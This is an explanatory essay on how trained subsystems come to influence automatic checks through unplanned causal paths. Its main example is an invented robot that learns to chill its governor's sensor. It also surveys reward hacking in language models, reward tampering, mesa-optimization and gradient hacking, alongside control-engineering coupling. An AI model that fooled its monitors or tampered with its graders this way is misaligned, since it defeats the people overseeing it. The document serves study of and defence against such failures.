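# How learned subsystems acquire unintended influence over automatic components of a larger system

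## The parts of the problem and a simple example

Many systems, living and built, combine a part that learns with parts that run by themselves. A learned subsystem is a part whose behaviour has been shaped by feedback. It usually plans or controls something, as the software that chooses a robot's route does. An automatic component is a part that should respond to its own inputs by its own rule, without the learned subsystem steering it. Examples include reflexes, speed limiters and programs that grade answers. A component is called automatic because of its job, whether its rule came from an engineer, evolution or training.

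The parts usually share something, perhaps a body, a power supply or a block of memory. A coupling is any causal connection between them, whether or not either part has learned to use it. The learned subsystem can affect the automatic component through couplings that no designer planned, and training can strengthen whichever of these raise the score. Control engineers, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have all met versions of this problem, which has no settled name.

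### Three real pairs

Breathing can be automatic or voluntary. Circuits in the brainstem, the stalk between the brain and the spinal cord, maintain the automatic rhythm, and networks that include the cortex, the brain's outer layer, take over when a person breathes on purpose. *The Cerebral Cost of Breathing* (Sharman, Gallea and colleagues, 2014) describes a woman born with a rare disorder of automatic breathing, who breathes adequately while awake but needs a ventilator when she sleeps. Injuries to the brainstem centres can abolish breathing, but injuries to the cortex's respiratory areas do not, according to *The integrated brain network that controls respiration*.

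In machine learning, a controller often works with a world model, a learned component that predicts how an action will change the surroundings. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent tries out many sequences of actions in the model and selects the one with the highest predicted reward. The controller is meant to collect reward, while the world model is meant to predict correctly, whether the predicted reward is high or low.

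The last pair is inside a single neural network. Anthropic's post *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents evidence that its model Claude does multi-step reasoning with a small set of internal patterns, while grammar, fluent speech and simple recall mostly run without them. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as Claude processed a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked only to continue the passage. The boundary between deliberate and routine processing is much less clear here than in the other two cases. Nobody built two separate modules, and the technical paper behind the post, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes its method as capturing the division only approximately.

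### Rewards, gradients and feedback loops

A policy is the rule a controller uses to turn its inputs into actions. For example, *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that takes in joint positions, body rotation and a speed command, among other inputs, and outputs 16 numbers: a target angle for each of twelve leg joints and a target speed for each of four wheels. A neural network computes these outputs from the inputs, and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights.

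Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, sets those weights without anyone showing the controller the right action. The controller acts, a formula scores the result, and the training procedure makes the actions that came before a high score more likely. Anything the formula leaves out influences training only if it affects something the formula counts.

Gradient descent is the usual way of changing the weights. It calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower some measure of error, moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. A world model can learn this way from the difference between the state it predicted and the state that followed. Reinforcement learning commonly uses gradients too, but to increase reward instead of reducing error. Gradient descent and reinforcement learning therefore describe different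 aspects of training, and both terms often apply to the same system.

Training can also connect two components. In the agent of *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), the world model first learns to predict video from actions. The policy later improves by reinforcement learning on sequences that the world model generates, with no further contact with the real environment. A survey, *World Models* (2026), describes methods that also pass gradients back through the generated sequences. The policy's weights then change according to the world model's predictions, including any errors in them.

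Training also has to determine which of many actions or weights to change, a problem called credit assignment. This is harder when consequences arrive late, unless something turns them into an earlier signal. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a walking robot. An extra 10 watts of heating in a leg motor warms it by about half a degree over 20 seconds, but would eventually warm it by roughly 20 degrees. A training episode lasts only a few seconds, so a reward based on the current temperature can hardly distinguish a good gait from a bad one.

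Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes a particular input, and unlike weights, they do not persist from one input to the next. In a language model, each layer reads from a running list of activations and adds its own results to that list, so routine and deliberate processing use the same memory.

In a feedback loop, a controller acts on a process, a sensor measures the effect, and the controller uses the measurement to choose its next action. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) adds another component, the controller's internal picture of the current state of the process. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that a controller can follow a sound rule and still cause an accident if this picture is wrong, which happens when feedback is incorrect, missing or late.

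### An invented example: the delivery robot

A hypothetical robot, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, carries parcels across a warehouse all day. A learned planner selects the route, and its reward is the number of deliveries per hour. A fixed governor limits the robot's speed to protect the motor. It averages the readings from a temperature sensor on the motor over the last 60 seconds. The speed limit is 2 metres per second while the average is below 70 °C, and 1 metre per second otherwise.

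The direct route is 120 metres long. On a busy shift the motor warms up, the average passes 70 °C and the governor slows the robot to the lower limit, so each trip takes 120 seconds. Another route is 130 metres long and goes past the door of a cold store. The draught chills the sensor but leaves the motor just as hot. Since the robot passes the door every trip, nearly every 60-second average includes some chilled readings and stays below 70 °C. The robot keeps moving at 2 metres per second and finishes each trip in 65 seconds.

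Suppose that the planner picks one route at the start of each shift and that each trip counts as one delivery, with no time for loading. The direct route then yields 30 deliveries an hour and the longer one about 55. If *p* is the probability that the planner picks the longer route, its expected reward is

30(1 − *p*) + 55*p* = 30 + 25*p*.

The slope is positive for every value of *p*, so each training step that follows it makes the longer route more likely, until the planner almost always picks it. The temperature, governor and motor don't appear in the expression because their effects are already included in the difference between 30 and 55.

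The detour saves time only because the draught changes the governor's output. Without the governor, the direct route would take 60 seconds and the detour 65. With the governor in place and the cold door shut, the direct route would take 120 seconds and the detour 130.

An inspector could take this robot apart and find nothing broken. The governor applies its rule to the readings exactly as its designer wrote it, and the planner finds the route with the most deliveries, as its designer asked. The planner may have no input from the sensor and no representation of "disabling" anything, since a map and a record of trip times are enough to find that route. Yet the motor now runs hot at full speed for the whole shift, which the governor exists to prevent. The governor's rule protected the motor only while the sensor's reading followed the motor's temperature, and the planner has settled on the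 one route where the reading doesn't.

Real motors can also have a gap between the sensor reading and the core temperature. *Estimation and Control of Motor Core Temperature with Online Learning* (2024) treats a motor as two stores of heat, the core and the housing, with a thermal resistance between them and another between the housing and the air. The sensor sits on the housing. The model implies that under a steady load the core is hotter than the housing by the heat flow times the resistance between them, so the gap grows as the motor works harder. The invented draught exaggerates the effect, because a chilled housing would in time draw more heat out of the core as well. A real cold door would probably cool the core somewhat, though less than the drop in the reading suggested.

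Safety engineers know that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Leveson describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, which happened as operators were warming up a reactor after maintenance. An automatic protection system shut a line to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots that were forming. In her analysis, the protective equipment worked as designed. Moerdijk had no learned planner, so the case supports only one part of the robot example, that working components can together defeat a protection. The other part is that training searches for such a combination and keeps it.

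### The influence that the designer wanted

The planner can acceptably influence the governor in some ways. Suppose the planner pulls away slowly and avoids hard braking, so the motor produces less heat. The 60-second average stays below 70 °C because the motor is actually cooler, and the governor leaves the higher limit in place. Here too the planner's behaviour has changed the governor's output, but the designer would welcome the change.

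In both cases the planner influences the governor, meaning that a change in the planner's behavior changes the governor's. This control is indirect because it works through the robot's movements, which the planner already commands. Someone who breathes fast to raise their heart rate also uses indirect control. Direct control would require a shorter path, such as permission to write a new threshold into the governor's memory. The gentle planner and the cold-door planner differ in how their movements affect the sensor reading. Gentle driving affects it through the motor, which is part of the intended interface, the set of paths by which the designer meant one part to affect another. The draught affects the sensor without going through the motor. Influence that training has shaped along a path outside this interface is unintended leverage, though the term needs a stricter definition than one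 example can supply.

Deliveries per hour cannot distinguish the two. If gentle driving on the direct route took 70 seconds, using the cold door would still earn more reward because it would be five seconds faster.

Robots with learned policies and built-in heat protection exist, and most of the published work on them concerns intended influence. Matsuzawa and colleagues found that the manufacturer's controller on their wheeled-legged robot concentrated heat in certain motors until a thermal shutdown stopped the robot. They suspected that the hip joints were slowly spreading outward under load, so they trained a policy that lifts the feet at regular intervals. With this policy, the robot covered about 2.8 kilometres without overheating.

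Ségas and colleagues changed the reward to keep their four-legged robot from overheating. The robot shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. They fitted a thermal model to it and penalised the policy for the temperatures the motors would eventually reach if it kept its current gait, which the model can calculate within a single stride. With a 5-kilogram load, an ordinary learned policy walked for 19 minutes before the shutdown. The new policy walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty, and its hottest motor was still 14 °C below the threshold. These are single runs, but the new policy was tested in a warmer room and drew 142 watts rather than 244, so it was producing less heat.

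That policy never receives a temperature reading. Heat affects it only through the reward during training, yet it learns a gait that keeps the shutdown from triggering. A learned subsystem can therefore influence an automatic component it has no information about, and that influence can be helpful or harmful. Even wanted influence can have drawbacks. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) reports that heavy temperature penalties can make a policy move cautiously even when the motors are cool, which gives a designer some reason to leave heat out of the reward and rely on the governor.

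Putting heat into the reward creates a separate path to unintended influence, because the policy can gain from anything that lowers the predicted temperature. In the thermal model of Ségas and colleagues, faster movement brings more cooling air. They feed the commanded speed into the reward instead of the measured speed "to prevent reward hacking", meaning the policy raising its score in a way they did not intend. They do not describe the hack, but with measured speed, a policy could presumably have lowered its predicted temperature by moving faster than commanded. They also plan a governor that adjusts the commanded speed using the model's live predictions.

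## When influence counts as unintended leverage

In the warehouse example, driving gently and driving past the cold store both raise the governor's speed limit, and both lead to more deliveries. A definition of unintended leverage has to distinguish between them. It also has to exclude accidents, in which a learned subsystem disturbs an automatic component and gains nothing from it.

### Building the definition

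Unintended leverage requires at least a causal path from the learned subsystem to the automatic component. An engineer can establish that one exists by intervening, which means setting a variable from outside to see what it causes. If the engineer overrides the planner on a busy shift and sends the robot on the long route past the cold store, the speed limit will rise from 1 metre per second to 2. Observation alone could mislead. If the planner chose the long route only on quiet shifts, when the motor stays cool anyway, the long route and the high limit would occur together even with the cold store's door shut.

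Moving the component along this path must also raise the learned subsystem's objective. The two routes differ in length as well as in their effect on the speed limit, so to test this the engineer has to change the limit alone. On the cold-store route the robot makes about 55 deliveries an hour. If the engineer keeps it on that route but holds the limit at 1 metre per second, as it would be on the direct route, each trip takes 130 seconds and the count falls to about 28, so the higher limit accounts for about half the deliveries.

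Training must also have produced the behaviour because it helps the subsystem in this way. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing this by checking whether the system would have ended up with a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it fails the test because it would be the same rock if the pipe were wider. The delivery planner passes because retraining would change its route. If the engineer shuts the cold door, or fixes the limit at 2 metres per second, the draught can no longer change the limit. The detour is then slower than the direct route, and retraining would bring the planner back to the direct route.

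A finished planner with fixed weights would fail this test, since it would keep taking the detour after someone shut the door. Kenton and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with a thermostat. An installed thermostat doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore include the process that created the system in what has to adapt, which for most learned policies is training.

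Influence counts as leverage when there is a causal path, a payoff and training that responded to the payoff. Gentle driving meets these conditions if training selected it because a cool motor keeps the limit high. Leverage is unintended when its path also lies outside the intended interface. Gentle driving stays inside the interface because it works through the motor's temperature, while the draught falls outside it because it bypasses the motor. The definition doesn't require the planner to represent the governor or the result to be harmful.

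### Causal influence diagrams

Researchers who study the incentives of learning systems often draw them as causal influence diagrams. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes these as causal networks with two extra kinds of node: decision nodes, where a policy chooses actions from what it observes, and utility nodes, which hold the scores. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another, and the arrows never form a loop. Let the robot's decision cover both its route and how gently it drives. The diagram then contains these chains:

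- decision → motor temperature → sensor reading → speed limit → deliveries
- decision → sensor reading → speed limit → deliveries
- decision → deliveries

The short chain at the end stands for the length of the route, and the one above it for the draught.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, a precise form of the payoff comparison above. Take a variable *X*, such as the speed limit, and let *X*(*d*) be the value it would have under some alternative decision *d*. An instrumental control incentive on *X* exists if, for every optimal policy,

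E[*U* with *X* changed to *X*(*d*)] ≠ E[*U*],

where *U* is the total utility and E is the expected value given what the policy observes. Everything else stays as the optimal policy would have it, so any difference in utility comes through *X*. For the robot, the left side is 28 deliveries an hour and the right side is 55.

Calculating those numbers requires a full model of the warehouse. Everitt and colleagues prove a simpler test that needs only the diagram. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through *X* to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect *X* or *X* cannot affect the score, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. To prove the converse, they show how to construct a model for any diagram with such a path so that the two sides differ.

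To say that a diagram "admits" an incentive therefore means only that the incentive is possible for some system with those arrows. If the cold air were too weak to bring the average below 70 °C, the robot's diagram would look the same, but the robot would gain nothing from the detour. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot compare the strengths of incentives, has difficulty with causal relationships that change over time, and requires someone to know the arrows beforehand.

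Even a strong incentive may have no effect on what a system learns. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would find that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

They built a small task to show the difference. A learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best immediate prediction for each is zero. But whenever its prediction for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number loses all its variance on the next round and becomes trivial to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number, but removes the first number's variance from the expected error on the next round. Over many rounds,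 this lowers the total error if that variance is more than 0.25.

Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never adopted the trick of predicting above 0.5 to make later rounds easier, because gradient descent reduces the error on the current round and the trick increases it. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, learners often did adopt the trick, because those that happened to predict above 0.5 got easier rounds, scored well and were copied. The task and the measure of error were the same in both setups, so a diagram of them would not have predicted the different results.

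### Blocking a path in the objective

The speed limit would admit an instrumental control incentive even with the cold door shut, because gentle driving also raises it. The graphical test applies to variables, but the intended interface is a set of paths, and two paths can run through the same variable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to treat paths separately, by training an agent only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through a "delicate" variable, one that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. Training scores each action as if the delicate variable had the value it would have had under a default action.

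In the simplest demonstration by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and collects 10. Their method instead calculates the score as if the person always stayed on the path, so the short path is worth nothing and the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent uses the short path, because the method removes the incentive to move the person without making the agent ignore where the person is.

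The same method could treat the robot's speed limit as delicate, with ordinary driving on the direct route as the default. Every plan would then get the score it would earn at 1 metre per second, which is 30 for the direct route and 28 for the detour. The robot would no longer prefer the detour, but gentle driving would no longer score higher for keeping the motor cool either. A more selective objective would block only the arrow from the decision to the sensor reading, by using a simulator to calculate the reading from the motor's temperature with no draught. The detour would still score 28, but gentle driving on the direct route, at 70 seconds a trip, would score 51.

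The selective version requires the designer to draw the arrow for the draught, but in the example nobody had thought of the draught. The designer could list the permitted paths and block all others, but would still need a simulator in which only those paths exist. Farquhar and colleagues say that experiments alone cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step, so the designer needs either a simulator or further assumptions. The designer also needs a default policy, at least partial observation of the delicate variable, and a decision about what counts as delicate.

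The designer must also have reason to believe that the variable is stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to damage it by accident. Suppose the cold-store route were 110 metres long. The planner would score it at 33 deliveries an hour, assuming a speed of 1 metre per second, and would choose it only because it was short. The draught would still chill the sensor and the motor would still run hot. Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in those preferences but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

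### An argument for expecting it

The argument for expecting unintended leverage has four premises, each open to a serious objection: an unplanned path exists, using it benefits the subsystem, training leads the subsystem to it, and no penalty outweighs the benefit.

Causal paths between the parts are likely because the parts share so much. A designer can cut couplings, and Everitt and colleagues prove that without a directed path there is no instrumental control incentive, however capable the learner. But it is hard to know that no path remains. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers already know many causal relationships because these follow from design choices. That seems right for wiring and software permissions, but much less so for draughts of air.

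A controller often gains nothing by using a path to influence an automatic component. If it plans with a world model, for example, distorting the model's predictions would usually reduce its reward. This is a good objection wherever the score depends on what really happens. It fails where the automatic component restricts the controller, as the governor does, or where that component supplies the score. A policy that trains on sequences from its own world model can gain from errors in that model, at least until someone tests the policy in the real environment.

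The premise about training has the most direct evidence against it, much of it from research on reward hacking in language models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight off-the-shelf models with a reward they could exploit, and only two learned to do so. When the models were first primed with supervised training, two others reached hacking rates of 80 to 90 per cent, but Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero. *SimHack* (2026) found that the same starting model could begin hacking at very different times depending on the order of the training prompts, the learning rate and the number of attempts per prompt. A model that hacked more often before training could even take longer to reach the point where hacking dominated. Knowing that an exploit is available therefore does little by itself to predict when, or whether, a model will learn to use it in a given training run.

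Some exploits are much easier to find than others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared different reward biases and found that hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478 of training. It began sooner when the biased feature was correlated with doing the task properly early in training. By this standard, the cold-store route would be easy to find because it is also a good way to deliver a parcel, and a planner that tries different routes will probably try it. Switching off a governor through an obscure sequence of steering movements would be hard to find.

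A designer can also keep certain outcomes from influencing training. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent on the immediate reward for each action, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The later outcomes themselves never reinforce the action, so training does not encourage exploits that take several steps. This wouldn't help with the delivery robot, because each decision covers a whole shift and the extra deliveries arrive before the shift ends. Krueger and colleagues also show that an outer loop can reintroduce long-term outcomes into training meant to be short-sighted.

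A designer who can't list every path can often still penalise the harm. In the ice-cream example, a penalty of 11 for pushing would leave the pushing agent with −1, less than the 1 it would get by taking the long path. For the robot, the designer could penalise a hot motor, but the penalty would need to use a separate sensor, or a thermal model that the draught doesn't affect. If it used the governor's own sensor, driving past the cold door would lower the penalty too.

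These objections make it unlikely that any one coupling turns into leverage, but a system may have many couplings, and one is enough. If a system had 20 couplings, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of meeting all the conditions, the chance that at least one met them would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real couplings wouldn't be independent. The argument is a reason to inspect a system, but it doesn't estimate how often an inspection would find leverage.

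### Side effects, reward tampering and mesa-optimization

A side effect can be large, predictable and harmful without being leverage. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. They test whether he intended an outcome by asking what he would do if it were guaranteed anyway. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were guaranteed the money, but he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed regardless. He therefore intended to get the money, and the car's destruction was a side effect.

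The robot's longer route presumably wears out its tyres faster. Training would still favour the detour if the direct route caused just as much wear, so the wear is a side effect. But training would switch to the direct route if it came with the high speed limit, so the limit is the reason for the detour. Ward and colleagues prove that their graphical criteria for intention match those for an instrumental control incentive. But their main definition of intention depends on the agent's beliefs, so a planner that doesn't represent the governor could have leverage over it without having any intentions about it in that sense.

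Intended top-down control differs from unintended leverage only in the path the influence takes. For example, a planner that sets the target walking speed for a separate leg controller has leverage over that controller, but through an interface that someone built for this purpose.

Reward tampering is influence over the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also lists influencing the people whose feedback trains a learned reward function. When training has taught a policy to do any of these through a path the designer didn't intend, the grader is the automatic component being influenced. Leverage can also occur without reward tampering, as it does with the delivery robot, whose reward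 counts real parcels correctly while the false reading goes to the governor.

Mesa-optimization, by contrast, describes how a learned model works internally. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that does this. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimizer, because a person did the searching for a shape that would work. Hubinger and colleagues warn that "mesa-optimizer" does not mean a subsystem or "subagent" within the network.

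The delivery planner could have leverage over the governor even if it were just a short table of routes and preferences, with no search inside it. A mesa-optimizer might also have no unintended path to any other component. The distinction matters most after training, when a table would keep sending the robot past the same door, but a planner that searches and updates its record of trip times could discover a second cold door that nobody had opened during training. Such a planner could pass the test of Kenton and colleagues with its weights fixed, because it changes its behaviour when the consequences change. Gradient hacking, the hypothetical case of a model that steers its own training, would combine mesa-optimization with leverage over the training process.

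### Asking a part to do X

In *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss a closely related problem they call subsystem alignment, which is how to keep the parts of one agent from working against each other. They illustrate it with a deliberately crude agent that has two parts. An epistemic part tries to form accurate beliefs, and an instrumental part uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the instrumental part becomes much more capable than the epistemic part, it may do better by fooling the epistemic part than by changing the world. Demski and Garrabrant admit that real subsystems are rarely separate agents with their own goals, but they think the conflict is hard to avoid.

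The difficulty, as they put it, is how to ask a subsystem to "do X" instead of "convince the wider system that I'm doing X". A causal diagram makes the difference fairly exact. Let X be keeping the motor cool, and let the sensor reading be the evidence for X. If every path from the planner's decision to the reading goes through the motor's temperature, the planner can improve the reading only by doing X. The draught adds a path that bypasses the motor's temperature, so training favours whichever way of improving the reading takes less time, which here is the cold door.

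One response is to give the subsystem the whole system's goal, so that it has no reason to merely appear to succeed. The planner's reward could include the life of the motor, the cost of repairs and everything else the warehouse's owner cares about. But this works against the reason for dividing up a task, which is to give each part a smaller problem to solve. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a house-building agent that creates a subsystem to build stairs. The subsystem's goal should be to build stairs that suit the house, but it shouldn't become a second house-builder inside the first. They don't offer a general method for achieving this, but they think it might be manageable for parts that people design completely, and harder for parts found by searching through many possible programs, as trained networks are.

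They also recommend what they call robustness to relative scale, which means that a design shouldn't depend on its parts being about equally capable. The governor's rule doesn't improve after installation, but the planner improves with training, so a check that was adequate against an early version of the planner may not be adequate later.

### A path the designer would have approved of

Suppose a vent along the detour blows cool air over the whole motor, so that the motor and the sensor cool together. The designer doesn't know about the vent but would welcome it. Training shapes the planner to use the vent, and the plan for how the parts should interact doesn't include this path of influence. The definition therefore counts it as unintended leverage, even though it protects the motor as the designer wanted.

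The intended interface is easier to check against a design document if it includes only the paths the designer meant. A wider definition would also include any path the designer would approve of on learning about it. That fits the everyday feeling that nothing has gone wrong here, but it requires guessing what the designer would think, so two engineers who agree about how the robot works could still disagree about whether a path belongs to the interface.

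Flagging the vent also seems useful because nobody has tested what the robot does if the vent closes or starts blowing on the sensor alone. Whether the influence is welcome is a separate question. Krueger and colleagues likewise call a related phenomenon, in which learners change the data they will later receive, neither good nor bad in itself. Their example of a desirable case is a collision warning that makes its own prediction false because the driver brakes.

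### A brain has no designer

Brains pose a harder problem, because nobody intended their interfaces. Many philosophers of biology define an organ's function as the effect for which natural selection kept it. The heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but its function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive. By analogy, the interface between two parts of a brain would be the set of paths that selection kept because of the effects one part has on the other through them.

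Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a training process that produced human brains, but they offer this only as an analogy and say the real situation is more complicated. One complication is that evolution built people's reflexes, but each person learns how to use them, sometimes for ends that evolution never favoured. Hubinger and colleagues mention, for example, the decision not to have children.

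A person might learn to breathe fast before a race to raise their heart rate. An experimenter can check the causal path by asking people to breathe fast and measuring their pulse, and can also test whether this person would drop the habit if it stopped raising their heart rate. Those checks would support a claim of leverage without reference to a designer. Whether the leverage is "unintended" depends on why selection kept the connection between breathing and heart rate, which no specification records. Without evidence about that history, it is safer to call the behaviour "leverage" than "unintended leverage".

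## Coupling between controllers in engineered systems

Two controllers can disturb each other even if neither learns. Process engineers have long dealt with this, because a refinery or a cement works has many control loops acting on the same material. Each loop usually adjusts one valve or motor to keep one measurement at its target, and the designer has to decide which valve or motor to pair with which measurement. The most widely used tool for this is probably still the relative gain, which Bristol proposed in 1966, according to *Resolving issues of scaling for gramian based input-output pairing methods* (2019).

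### Relative gain

Take an invented oven with two zones, a burner for each, and a fan that blows hot air between them. Opening burner 1's fuel valve by one per cent eventually warms zone 1 by 2 °C and zone 2 by 1 °C. The same change to burner 2 warms zone 1 by 1.5 °C and zone 2 by 1 °C. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the changes in the valves, the changes in temperature are

*y*₁ = *K*₁₁*u*₁ + *K*₁₂*u*₂

*y*₂ = *K*₂₁*u*₁ + *K*₂₂*u*₂

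with *K*₁₁ = 2, *K*₁₂ = 1.5, *K*₂₁ = 1 and *K*₂₂ = 1. These numbers are called gains.

Controller 1 uses burner 1 to hold zone 1 at its target, and controller 2 uses burner 2 to hold zone 2. With controller 2 switched off, an extra one per cent on burner 1 warms zone 1 by 2 °C. With controller 2 running, the same change also warms zone 2, so controller 2 turns burner 2 down until *y*₂ is back to zero. That requires *u*₂ = −(*K*₂₁/*K*₂₂)*u*₁, and putting this into the first equation gives

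*y*₁ = (*K*₁₁ − *K*₁₂*K*₂₁/*K*₂₂)*u*₁.

Here controller 2 turns burner 2 down by one per cent, which cools zone 1 by 1.5 °C, so zone 1 ends up only 0.5 °C warmer. The relative gain λ is the gain with the other loop off divided by the gain with it on:

λ = 1/(1 − *K*₁₂*K*₂₁/(*K*₁₁*K*₂₂)) = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4.

*On Use of the Moore-Penrose Pseudoinverse for Evaluating the RGA* (2021) gives the same definition for any number of loops and assumes that the other loops hold their measurements perfectly constant.

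When λ is near 1, the other loop makes little difference and the designer can tune each controller separately. When λ is far above 1, the other loop cancels most of what the controller does. If a designer tunes controller 1 for the gain of 0.5, it will be four times too strong whenever an operator switches controller 2 off, and zone 1 may start to oscillate. Small errors in the model also matter when λ is large. If *K*₁₂ were 1.9, λ would be 20, and if it were 2.1, λ would be −20.

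A negative λ means that the other loop reverses the controller's effect. This would happen in the oven if the designer swapped the burners, so that burner 2 controlled zone 1. Burner 2 alone warms zone 1 by 1.5 °C, but the other controller would respond by turning burner 1 down one per cent, which cools zone 1 by 2 °C. The net effect is −0.5 °C, so λ is −3. If zone 1 was cold, its controller would open burner 2, make the zone colder, and then open the burner further. Reversing the controller's response would solve this only while the other loop was on.

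*A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (2026) applies the method to a model of a cement plant. In one set of seven pairings, five have relative gains between 0.90 and 1.11, but the pairing that controls the kiln's oxygen level has a relative gain of 4.91. Modeling the cooling air as three separate flows instead of one uniform flow changed the recommended pairings, so the result depends partly on how the engineer models the plant.

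The formula also assumes that the other loop has had time to respond. If controller 2 takes ten minutes to correct zone 2, burner 1 has close to its full effect on zone 1 at first and a quarter of that effect later. Designers often use this delay by separating time scales, making one loop so much faster than the other that it settles before the slower one has moved far.

### Integrator windup

Many controllers respond to a running total of past errors as well as to the current error. Without that total, a robot climbing a slope might settle slightly below the requested speed. The growing total makes the controller push harder until the gap closes. If something prevents the gap from closing, the total keeps growing, which engineers call integrator windup.

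Suppose the delivery robot has a speed controller between its planner and its motor. The motor is hot, so the governor limits the robot to 1 metre per second, but the planner requests 2 metres per second for 30 seconds. The speed controller's stored error grows by 1 metre every second and reaches 30 metres. The robot then enters an area where people walk, and the planner requests 0.5 metres per second. The robot is now going 0.5 metres per second too fast, so the stored error shrinks by half a metre every second and takes a minute to clear. If the speed controller used only the stored error, the robot would travel 60 metres through the area at twice the requested speed. A term that reacted to the current error would shorten the delay.

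The usual remedy is to stop accumulating error while the output is at its limit, or to reduce the accumulated error according to the difference between the requested and delivered output. Both methods require a signal from the governor to the speed controller. Without that signal, the governor still affects the speed controller, because the accumulated error grows while the governor holds the robot back. This effect continues after the request has changed.

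### Instability in adaptive control

An adaptive controller changes its own parameters while it runs, so it is somewhere between a fixed controller and a learned policy. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the early interest to autopilots for aircraft that flew in a wide range of conditions. In a common design, a reference model calculates how the process should respond, and the controller adjusts its parameters according to the difference between that response and the real one. An early rule used gradient descent on this error, but it could make the system unstable. By the end of the 1970s, engineers had developed better rules and proved that they were stable.

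The proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the structure of the process. Real equipment also has unmodelled dynamics, fast responses that the designer's model leaves out, such as the bending of a metal arm. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated a simple process with a fast, heavily damped response that the controller's design ignored. The system became unstable when the target varied at about 2.6 cycles a second. At that frequency the process lagged by half a cycle, so corrections reinforced the error they were meant to cancel. The system remained stable when the target varied at about half that frequency.

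They also held the target constant and added a small disturbance to the output at the lower frequency. The output seemed to settle into a steady wobble, but one of the controller's parameters kept drifting until the controller became unstable. The adjustment rule changes a parameter *k* at a rate equal to the error multiplied by another signal in the loop, and the disturbance enters both. If the error is *a* sin(ω*t* + φ) and the other signal is *b* + *c* sin ω*t*, then

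*k*(*t*) = *k*₀ + ½*ac* cos φ · *t* + terms that stay bounded.

The two waves have the same frequency, so their product generally has a nonzero average, which the controller keeps adding to the parameter. A smaller disturbance only delays the instability. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time.

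Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded in 1983 that the existing adaptive control algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". The 1985 journal version is more guarded and allows for their use where a backup controller or another safety net can guarantee stability. The journal also printed a commentary by Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, who accepted the simulations but explained them differently. He argued that a constant target contains only enough information to determine one parameter, while the controller was adjusting two. The two could therefore drift together along a curve of equally good values, much as many straight lines pass through a single point. His remedy, which he summarised as "don't fit a model to bad data", was to vary the target slowly and strongly enough to determine both parameters, or to stop adapting when the data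 are uninformative.

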